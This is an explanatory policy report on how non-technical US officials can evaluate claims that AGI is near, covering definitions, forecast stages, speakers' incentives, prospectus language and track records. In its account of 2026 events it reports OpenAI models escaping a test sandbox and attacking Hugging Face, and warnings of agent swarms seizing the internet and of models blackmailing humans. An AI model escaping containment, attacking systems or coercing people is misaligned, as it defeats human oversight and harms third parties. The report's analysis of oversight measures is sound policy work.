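# How US policymakers without technical training can assess claims that artificial general intelligence is near

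## What claims about near-term AGI say and who has to judge them

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental work at or above human level across many fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organization RAND, and *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, use similar definitions. Other people define AGI differently, and forecast dates for AGI change with the definition.

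An AGI claim is a statement that AGI, or a named step towards it, will or will not arrive by some date. "Not in the next twenty years" is therefore a claim too, and needs evidence as much as "by 2028" does. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested AGI could come within this decade. It also reports that more skeptical people put AGI ten to twenty years off, and that others think the idea is too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' attention yet. The Centre for Future Generations considers it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

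A few other terms come up often. A frontier company is one that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Compute is the computing power used to train and run those models. Forecasters rely on it because its growth depends on hardware economics and investment, which are easier to predict than new ideas. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or a named step towards it, will arrive, ideally given as probabilities by date (say, 10 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2035) rather than as a single year.

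As of December 2026, the best models work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write most of the code at the major AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and he describes similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Performance is still uneven. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 booklet from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a "jagged" profile, with strong results on some tasks, significant failures on others, and often a gap between what a system does in a test and what it does reliably in use.

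### The warnings of September 2026

The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could 'kill us all'* reports that in mid-July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in, but that Washington mostly carried on as before.

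That changed on September 8, when Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Both also said that present models are not an extinction threat, which was less widely repeated, though International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* includes it. They fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

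In an essay published four days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

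His remedy had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with an employee's access, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain perhaps a year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability, and he said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed within hours. Musk's whole comment, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, was "Dario is right." Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

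Members of Congress reacted quickly but disagreed about what to do. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of them, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, but Speaker Mike Johnson, also a Republican, warned that rushing to regulate in an emergency would lose the race to China. The House had four working days left before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The companies' show of unity did not extend to legislation. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI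 risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the firmest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would leave the industry to police itself.

President Trump answered that losing to China is the greater danger. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland on September 13 (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he called the fears a hoax and said that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

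In much of this exchange, Amodei and Coxon were forecasting what AI systems might soon be able to do, while Trump and Johnson were mostly ranking dangers. These positions are compatible, because someone who expects superhuman systems in two years may want the United States to have them first for that reason. When Trump said that something would not happen, he was also making a forecast, which deserves the same questions as Coxon's. The warnings also differed. Coxon reported what his colleagues believe, Hubinger gave a probability over ten years, and Amodei described a particular kind of attack within a year. Summarizing all of this as "AGI is near" would leave out most of what a staffer could check.

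In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, encouraged similar steps across the industry. He also outlined a law that would go further by requiring testing and audits and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

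### What officials have to decide

Someone in government has to approve or reject proposals like these, and most of those decisions depend partly on how soon AGI might come.

Budget decisions are the plainest example of how AGI timelines affect policy. In its August 2026 policy guide, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress asks Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. An appropriator who thinks AGI is decades away could reasonably build that capacity slowly, but one who takes a two-year timeline seriously has about two budget cycles to build it.

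In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on model testing that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Sanger and Volz point out that the review doesn't cover open-source models, which anyone can adapt. Congress could make the testing compulsory, lengthen it, widen it, or leave it unchanged.

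The case for export controls, the rules on what American firms may sell abroad, also depends on when AGI arrives. Advanced chips are the main source of compute, so the chips that Chinese companies can buy this year may affect who builds AGI first if it is three years away. If it is twenty years away, those chips will be obsolete by then, and the lost sales matter more. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked in September for a classified briefing that would cover Chinese access to advanced chips. Amodei wants Washington to keep the controls while it talks to Beijing about safety.

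Contingency plans get less attention than any of these. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in January that the US government had not yet developed robust plans for AI systems more capable than today's. A plan costs far less than a chip ban or a licensing system, and policymakers can make one without believing that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues compare this to planning for a war over Taiwan, which planners do even if they consider the war unlikely.

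Members of Congress, their staff and agency officials make these choices, and few of them have a background in machine learning. No single committee is responsible for AI, because it affects jobs, energy and the military as well as technology. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them. The same lawmaker thought it a waste for staff to learn much about AI when a select committee could do the work. People fairly often handle technical disputes this way, judging the messenger by tone and delegating the rest. But tone is poor evidence here, because a correct warning about something unprecedented would also sound extreme.

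### Why asking the experts does not settle it

Specialists disagree about AGI, so a layperson can't simply adopt their shared view, as would be sensible if they broadly agreed. Sarma and colleagues found that even coworkers with similar training who study the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Differing definitions explain only part of this disagreement. An office that consults one expert therefore gets an answer that depends heavily on which expert it chose.

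Averaging the forecasts does not help much either, because they are about different milestones. Some leaders of frontier companies expect AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers available to Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047, but the question was when machines would outperform humans at every task, which is harder than doing most mental work.

Expert opinion also changes faster than legislation, so testimony from a spring hearing can be out of date before the committee votes. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", but two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. 80000_Hours (2026) describes this reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Its host recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened, and they were shifting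 again by the time he published it.

Another difficulty is that almost no one outside the AI companies can see their unreleased models. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks wrote to the companies' leaders. The people with the best view of these models work for the firms that build them, so policymakers have reason to listen to them but also to want an outside check.

Even if the experts agreed on a number, officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers with identical forecasts may choose differently. Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, under which even a remote chance of a terrorist nuclear weapon required action. Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times that 1 percent, yet the government's response has been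 far lighter. This may be partly because officials doubt the estimate, but it also reflects a judgment about costs and rivals that computer scientists cannot make for politicians.

A non-specialist can find out exactly what someone is claiming, what the evidence measured, and what would change the claimant's mind. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) suggest that policymakers treat disagreement as a reason to act by getting better evidence sooner.

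### The published guides

Five guides for policymakers cover different parts of this work.

- Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, September 2025: does a test result support the claim that someone draws from it? Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, show how people use a respected science benchmark to back inflated claims about AI reasoning.
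- Federation of American Scientists, January 2026: what can the government usefully do before anyone knows the date? The answers came out of a forum of about 80 people at the Capitol in September 2025, and the stress is on "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking whichever forecast proves right.
- RAND, April 2026: how far can officials trust AGI forecasts, and how should they plan with them? Language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.
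- Federation of American Scientists, May 2026: what should an official ask a person who is proposing an AI policy? There are five questions, and the Federation ends with the most useful pair: what evidence would change your mind about this risk, and will it arrive before the chance to act has gone?
- Institute for Progress, August 2026: what should the government do about AI that increasingly carries out AI research? The authors propose 23 measures, which they chose partly because each would have some benefit even if such automation proves unlikely.

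The guides may reflect their funders' interests or be out of date. The Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, paid for the Federation's January report. Participants at the forum behind that report described the leading AI systems as largely tools that depend on human direction and oversight, but they did so ten months before the attack on Hugging Face.

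## Turning a claim into a statement that can be checked

Nobody can check the sentence "AGI is near" as it stands. Before weighing the evidence for such a claim, a staffer can write it out in full and send it back to the claimant to confirm or correct. The full version has six parts:

- the ability, named as a kind of work (maintaining software, designing drugs) and not as "intelligence";
- the standard of comparison, which might be a typical worker or the best expert in the field;
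- the stage, meaning whether the system will merely exist, be in wide use, or have visible effects on the economy or security;
- the date, to the day, because "by 2028" can mean the start of that year or the end of it;
- the probability, as a number, because people read "could" and "likely" very differently;
- the observation that would count against the claim.

Most public claims lack several of these. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has an outcome and a date but no probability. Trump's reply that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen" implies near certainty but has no date, so a listener can't tell whether he meant this decade or this century.

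When a forecast is stated as a probability, a single outcome can favor one forecaster over another without proving either wrong. Suppose one witness gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028, and a skeptical witness gives it 10 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecast isn't refuted, because it allowed a 40 percent chance of that result. But the skeptic gave that result a 90 percent chance, so the evidence favors the skeptic by 90 to 40. An official who trusted the two equally beforehand should now put about 69 percent of that trust in the skeptic. If the event does happen, the evidence favors the first witness by 60 to 10, and about 86 percent of the trust should go to that witness. Officials can rarely wait until 2028, so they would do well to ask both witnesses for an event that could happen within a year and to which they assign different probabilities.

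### What the main definitions measure

The ability and the standard of comparison cause the most trouble, because "AGI" covers both and people use it to mean different abilities and standards.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) supports the focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, but notes that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. It also notes that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it. A capable system that the law kept out of hospitals and courts might therefore never meet the charter's definition. The charter also leaves open which tasks count and how many make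 up "most".

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", a term no more settled than "artificial general intelligence". In the same guide, Sarma and colleagues define it both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the 2023 survey as asking about machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people, which adds a condition about cost. Under that definition, a system that could do nine in ten jobs would not count, though it would surely matter to Congress. When the researchers who ran that survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median date was 69 years later. Anyone who quotes a survey date to an official should therefore be able to provide the exact question the researchers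 were asked.

Morris and colleagues' framework replaces the single threshold with levels. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Skilled adults are people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The tasks include learning new skills but exclude physical work. In September 2023 they placed the best chatbots one level below Competent, at "Emerging", which means roughly as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. They think that many existing definitions of AGI fit the Competent level best, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional. Two people who both say "AGI" may therefore mean systems at the 50th and the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The framework has no standard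 set of tasks for deciding which level a system has reached.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply such a measurement in 2025. They divided intelligence into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on a well-tested psychological model of human cognition. They then adapted tests designed for people and scored AI systems against a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. Officials can track this score, but it doesn't show whether a system can finish a month-long project or do a job at a price anyone would pay. Nor does a score of 57 percent mean that 57 percent of the work of building artificial general intelligence is done.

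Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the levels framework, now uses two thresholds. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. His provisional estimate for minimal AGI has since risen to 65 percent before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026 in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His forecast is unusually complete because it includes an ability, a standard, a deadline about a year away and a probability. A policymaker's office would still want to know which tasks he has in mind and how many the agent may fail. It should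 also make sure nobody repeats the figure as a 65 percent chance of full AGI.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, sets a much harder test. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he now expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. His "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A pass would be hard to dispute, but almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed, so a system might do most office work better than people and still fail. A company would also have to build a model specially for the test, using a small fraction of the text that today's models learn from. If no company does, the lack of a pass won't show whether Hassabis was right.

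These definitions differ so much that people can look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI already exists. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that OpenAI's Astra model meets a definition of AGI that the firm had published thirteen months earlier. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd calls current AI impressively general but not yet AGI. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

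### The objection that AGI is not one threshold

Some AI researchers think it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive, because AI abilities are too uneven to reach that point all at once. If they stay uneven, no single quantity will rise toward human level, and researchers have not agreed on how to combine strengths and weaknesses into an overall judgment of whether a system is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues combine ten areas of ability into one score, but weighting the areas differently would change it.

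Sarma and colleagues reply that the idea of AGI remains coherent if it means performing every task at the level of a human expert. An uneven system then isn't AGI until its weakest ability reaches that level. They accept that unevenness makes progress toward AGI hard to interpret. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

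This answer works only for the strictest definition. OpenAI's charter and Sarma and colleagues' main definition both refer to "most" work, so somebody has to decide which tasks count and how heavily. The objection seems right for those definitions. But officials don't need to settle the matter to follow the advice Sarma and colleagues draw from it, which is to state exactly what the forecast is about and to track several abilities separately. Security policy requires both anyway, because dangerous abilities may come before AGI on any definition. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had such abilities, whether or not they counted as AGI.

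### Three stages that a date can refer to

Two people who agree on which ability they mean may still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment is when companies have built the ability into widely used products and workflows. Societal effect is when AI begins to measurably change productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between countries.

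Computer scientists mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right. Their forecasts would conflict only if either of them also believed that AGI would transform work soon after it existed.

The usual argument for a long gap is based on the history of electricity. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. If companies started adopting AGI in 2030 and the same delay applied, the gains would appear between 2050 and 2070.

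There are good reasons to doubt that the delay will be as long for AI. Companies can distribute software through the cloud almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough AI system might also help with its own adoption, for example by adapting to the way an office already works. People who expect slow change answer that signing up for a chatbot is very different from reorganizing a hospital around one, and that regulators, liability and a shortage of robots would slow the adoption of even an excellent system. AI's small economic effects so far are compatible with either view, since electricity also had little measurable effect on productivity at first. When a witness assumes a long or short delay, an office should ask what that assumption is based on.

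Which stage matters depends on the decision. Safety and security rules have to be based on what systems can do, because a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous even before it is sold. Labor and education policy can mostly be based on the economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. A workforce committee and an intelligence committee could therefore reasonably respond to the same forecast at different speeds.

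### Legal terms that differ from the technical ones

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a much broader meaning in the executive branch than AI far beyond human ability. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order signed on September 29, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, which would seem to include spam filters.

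An agency's announcement that it has adopted Super Intelligence is not evidence about AGI. A count of federal documents that mention superintelligence would jump in the autumn of 2026 for reasons unrelated to technology. Agencies also haven't switched completely. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms on the same State Department page. Representative Lieu wrote on X that he expects Congress to keep the older usage and to reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near actual superintelligence.

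The meaning may also change again. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and assess whether it should replace the current definition of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, although a binding rule could face a First Amendment challenge. If the rule survived, policymakers would need to read company filings with the same care as agency reports.

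Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and it has not become law, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The title suggests a ban on something that does not exist yet, but the bill would also outlaw systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) argues that it would reach AI already in use. A member who dismisses the bill because superintelligence is decades away, or supports it as a harmless precaution for the same reason, has overlooked the precursor traits. Staff can go through these traits one at a time and ask CAISI whether any current model has them. If one does, the ban would have an immediate effect, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

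Some frameworks avoid such words by setting a threshold in training compute. Officials can observe compute more easily than intelligence, but compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, and developers can design models to stay just under the threshold.

### The employees' letter, rewritten

The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier companies shows how much a claim can change as people pass it on. The blogger thezvi printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* when it had 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and more than 1,300 people eventually signed. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that slowing down would be possible later. Sanger and Volz instead described the letter as asking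 the industry to slow down. Representative Josh Gottheimer then endorsed the letter in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signers also had not requested.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) divided the argument behind the letter into three claims: frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, automating it would pose serious risks, and building the option to "pace" is a good way to address those risks. The division is useful because each claim needs a different kind of evidence, but the wording is IFP's. The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". That sentence reports a belief, so it would be true even if the companies were mistaken. It also says "could" and leaves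 out "fully". Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Such language probably helped to attract signatures, but it gives an official little to test.

One of the signers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has been more specific elsewhere. In May, he put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) explains that he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor by itself. His forecast gives a date and a probability, and the other parts below are one reasonable way to supply what it leaves out.

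| Part | In the letter | In checkable form |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "automating AI research" | Choosing the research ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and training a new frontier model |
| Standard of comparison | None | The new model improves on the old one by at least as much as the company's last generation built with human researchers did |
| Stage | Not stated | Capability: it happens inside one company, whether or not the model is released |
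| Date | "close" | December 31, 2028 |
| Probability | "could" | At least 60 percent |
| Evidence against | None | By the deadline, outside evaluators with full access to the frontier companies have found no such case |

The claim can be restated as "There is at least a 60 percent chance that by December 31, 2028, an AI system at a frontier company will have developed a new frontier model without people doing any of the research, and that the new model will improve on the company's last one by at least as much as that one improved on its predecessor." People could still set the goal, provide the computers and approve the safety checks. Evaluators should measure the improvement on tests they choose in advance.

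This version is stricter than Clark's, because he forecast a system that could plausibly do the work, and this version requires a system that has done it. He might give it a lower probability, and other signers might reject it, so the sentence has to go back to them. Checking it also depends on evaluators having access, since a company could otherwise reach this point without anyone outside knowing. It is also not a claim about AGI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task, and there could be a gap between the two.

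IFP finds some empirical support for the claim that automation is close, but considers the claims about risk and pacing harder to measure. The claim about risk also assumes that automation would make AI progress much faster. IFP allows that full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress, and the signers wrote that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. Forecasters can make this assumption checkable too. METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to define a "3X acceleration" of AI progress. The definition uses the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. An official could ask the signers whether they expect a 3X acceleration and what harm they think it would cause.

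Pacing is a policy, so policymakers can't test the claim about it by waiting for a particular date, but its supporters can still say what they would do and when. IFP proposes an "if-then" version that would specify in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and set a threshold for each. It would encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move staff and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Someone who doubts that automation is close could agree to those terms, because they would require little unless a company reached a threshold.

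## Judging the source of a claim

An office that has a claim in checkable form usually still lacks the data behind it, so it has to decide how far to trust the person making it. Four questions help:

- What does the speaker know that outsiders cannot find out?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?
- How did the speaker's earlier dated predictions turn out?
- What does the statement cost the speaker, especially if it is false?

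A bad answer to one of these questions means that the office needs more evidence from other sources before relying on the claim, not that the claim is false.

### What different speakers know and want

Leaders of frontier companies know the most about unreleased models, but they also gain the most if people believe them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* describes a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, a price that would be hard to justify if buyers expected AI to stop improving. The definition of AGI can also be worth money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

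Employees who resign have seen some of the same evidence, though their knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, adds that few students train for a career building something they think is impossible. Frontier companies therefore tend to hire people who already find AGI plausible, so agreement among their employees, including the signers of the July letter, is weaker evidence than it looks.

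Academic skeptics often have no financial stake in a frontier company, and they are trained to ask what an experiment really shows. But they can't see unreleased models, and those known for doubting AI may find it embarrassing to change their minds.

Investors want their shares to rise. In September Byron Deeter, whose firm Bessemer Venture Partners has invested in Anthropic, made two remarks on television that suited a shareholder. He played down the alarming passages in the company's draft prospectus, saying that people were "just reacting to a draft", and then praised the company for its unusual disclosures.

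Advocacy groups depend on donors, who may give more when a danger seems urgent. But these groups mostly work from public evidence, so an office can ask for it and judge it separately from the groups' conclusions.

### Near and far dates both serve someone

Predicting that AGI is near helps a company raise money and helps anyone who wants Congress to act quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper that said AGI could arrive as early as 2028 and asked for tighter export controls, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. Those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips that the controls restrict. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for supporting controls, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

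Companies that want to avoid regulation can benefit from either a distant or a near date for AGI. If the date is distant, there is little reason to license systems that nobody will be able to build for decades. A near date can make new rules look like a handicap in a race with China that the United States is about to win or lose. Staff therefore can't infer a speaker's interests from the date alone, and have to look at what the speaker is asking for and who would bear the burden.

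### What a false statement would cost

Anthropic has talked about the arrival of advanced AI in several settings, so its statements are useful for comparing costs.

People risk the least when they make a claim in an interview. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December 2025 that AI might begin to improve itself between 2027 and 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. If he is wrong, he will probably suffer only some embarrassment.

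A company risks somewhat more when it makes a claim in a submission to the government. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong is not, so the main penalty for a mistaken forecast is losing credibility with officials who may later regulate the company.

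Exaggeration is legally riskiest for a company in a securities filing, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for these filings, but once a registration takes effect, buyers can sue over a material false statement or a misleading omission, and an honest mistake is generally no defense for the company. Opinions get more protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

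Anthropic is much vaguer about timing in the filing. The draft that Reuters saw describes "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and run for weeks with little human help. This is essentially AGI, though the draft doesn't call it that, and the description gives no date. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports a passage about near-future models that could substantially automate AI development. "Near-future" and "could" commit the company to far less than "late 2026 or early 2027" did, and to less than the range of six to twelve months in Amodei's September warning.

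Any careful lawyer would take the dates out, so their absence doesn't show that Anthropic has lost confidence in its forecasts. It does give an official a reason to ask which parts of the forecast the company would repeat under legal liability. The company does repeat one part, its plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the core business strategy as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

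When Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the company is disclosing that it takes the possibility seriously, but an official can't get a probability from the warning. The State of AI, a news site, is only half right to argue that Anthropic risked little by talking of catastrophe until it had to do so in a prospectus. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk, but they have little reason to sue over a listed risk that never materializes, so lawyers list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's is still longer than SpaceX's, the Musk rocket company that also owns xAI. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risks out of 335 for Anthropic and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback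 from runaway AI*).

Statements about the present are probably the most useful part of a company's securities filing, because the company can't excuse errors in them as failed forecasts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. An official who doubts all of CEO Dario Amodei's predictions can still take this statement seriously.

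SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, so staff can read its prospectus in the same way. They will have to wait for OpenAI's prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the company to list next year.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The table gives some dated predictions and their status in early December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open. He now gives "minimal AGI" 65 percent before 2028 |
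| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans within five years | Missed |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Bryan Caplan, economist, January 2023 | No AI will reliably get A's on his exams by January 2029 | Overtaken. GPT-4 got an A on one two months later |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, with a few months left |
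| Demis Hassabis, March 2025 | Human-level AI in five to ten years | Open. He now expects it in two to three |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade before AI agents work properly | Overtaken. He changed his mind within two months |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 | Date passed. Scoring it requires a test of what counts as an intern |

Musk has the worst record here. He has twice predicted superhuman AI within a few years and twice been wrong, so his next date deserves little weight unless he offers new evidence. Legg has kept roughly the same date for fifteen years while the evidence changed. A single 50 percent forecast is weak evidence about his judgment whether or not it comes true, though his consistency will be impressive if AGI arrives on time.

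The skeptics in the table did no better than the enthusiasts, though Caplan, unlike most witnesses, bet money on his prediction. Some skeptical claims are harder to score because they have no date. In 2025, for instance, AI Now wrote that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only rework what people have already made. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. If those solutions also count as reworking existing mathematics, it is hard to see what would count against the claim.

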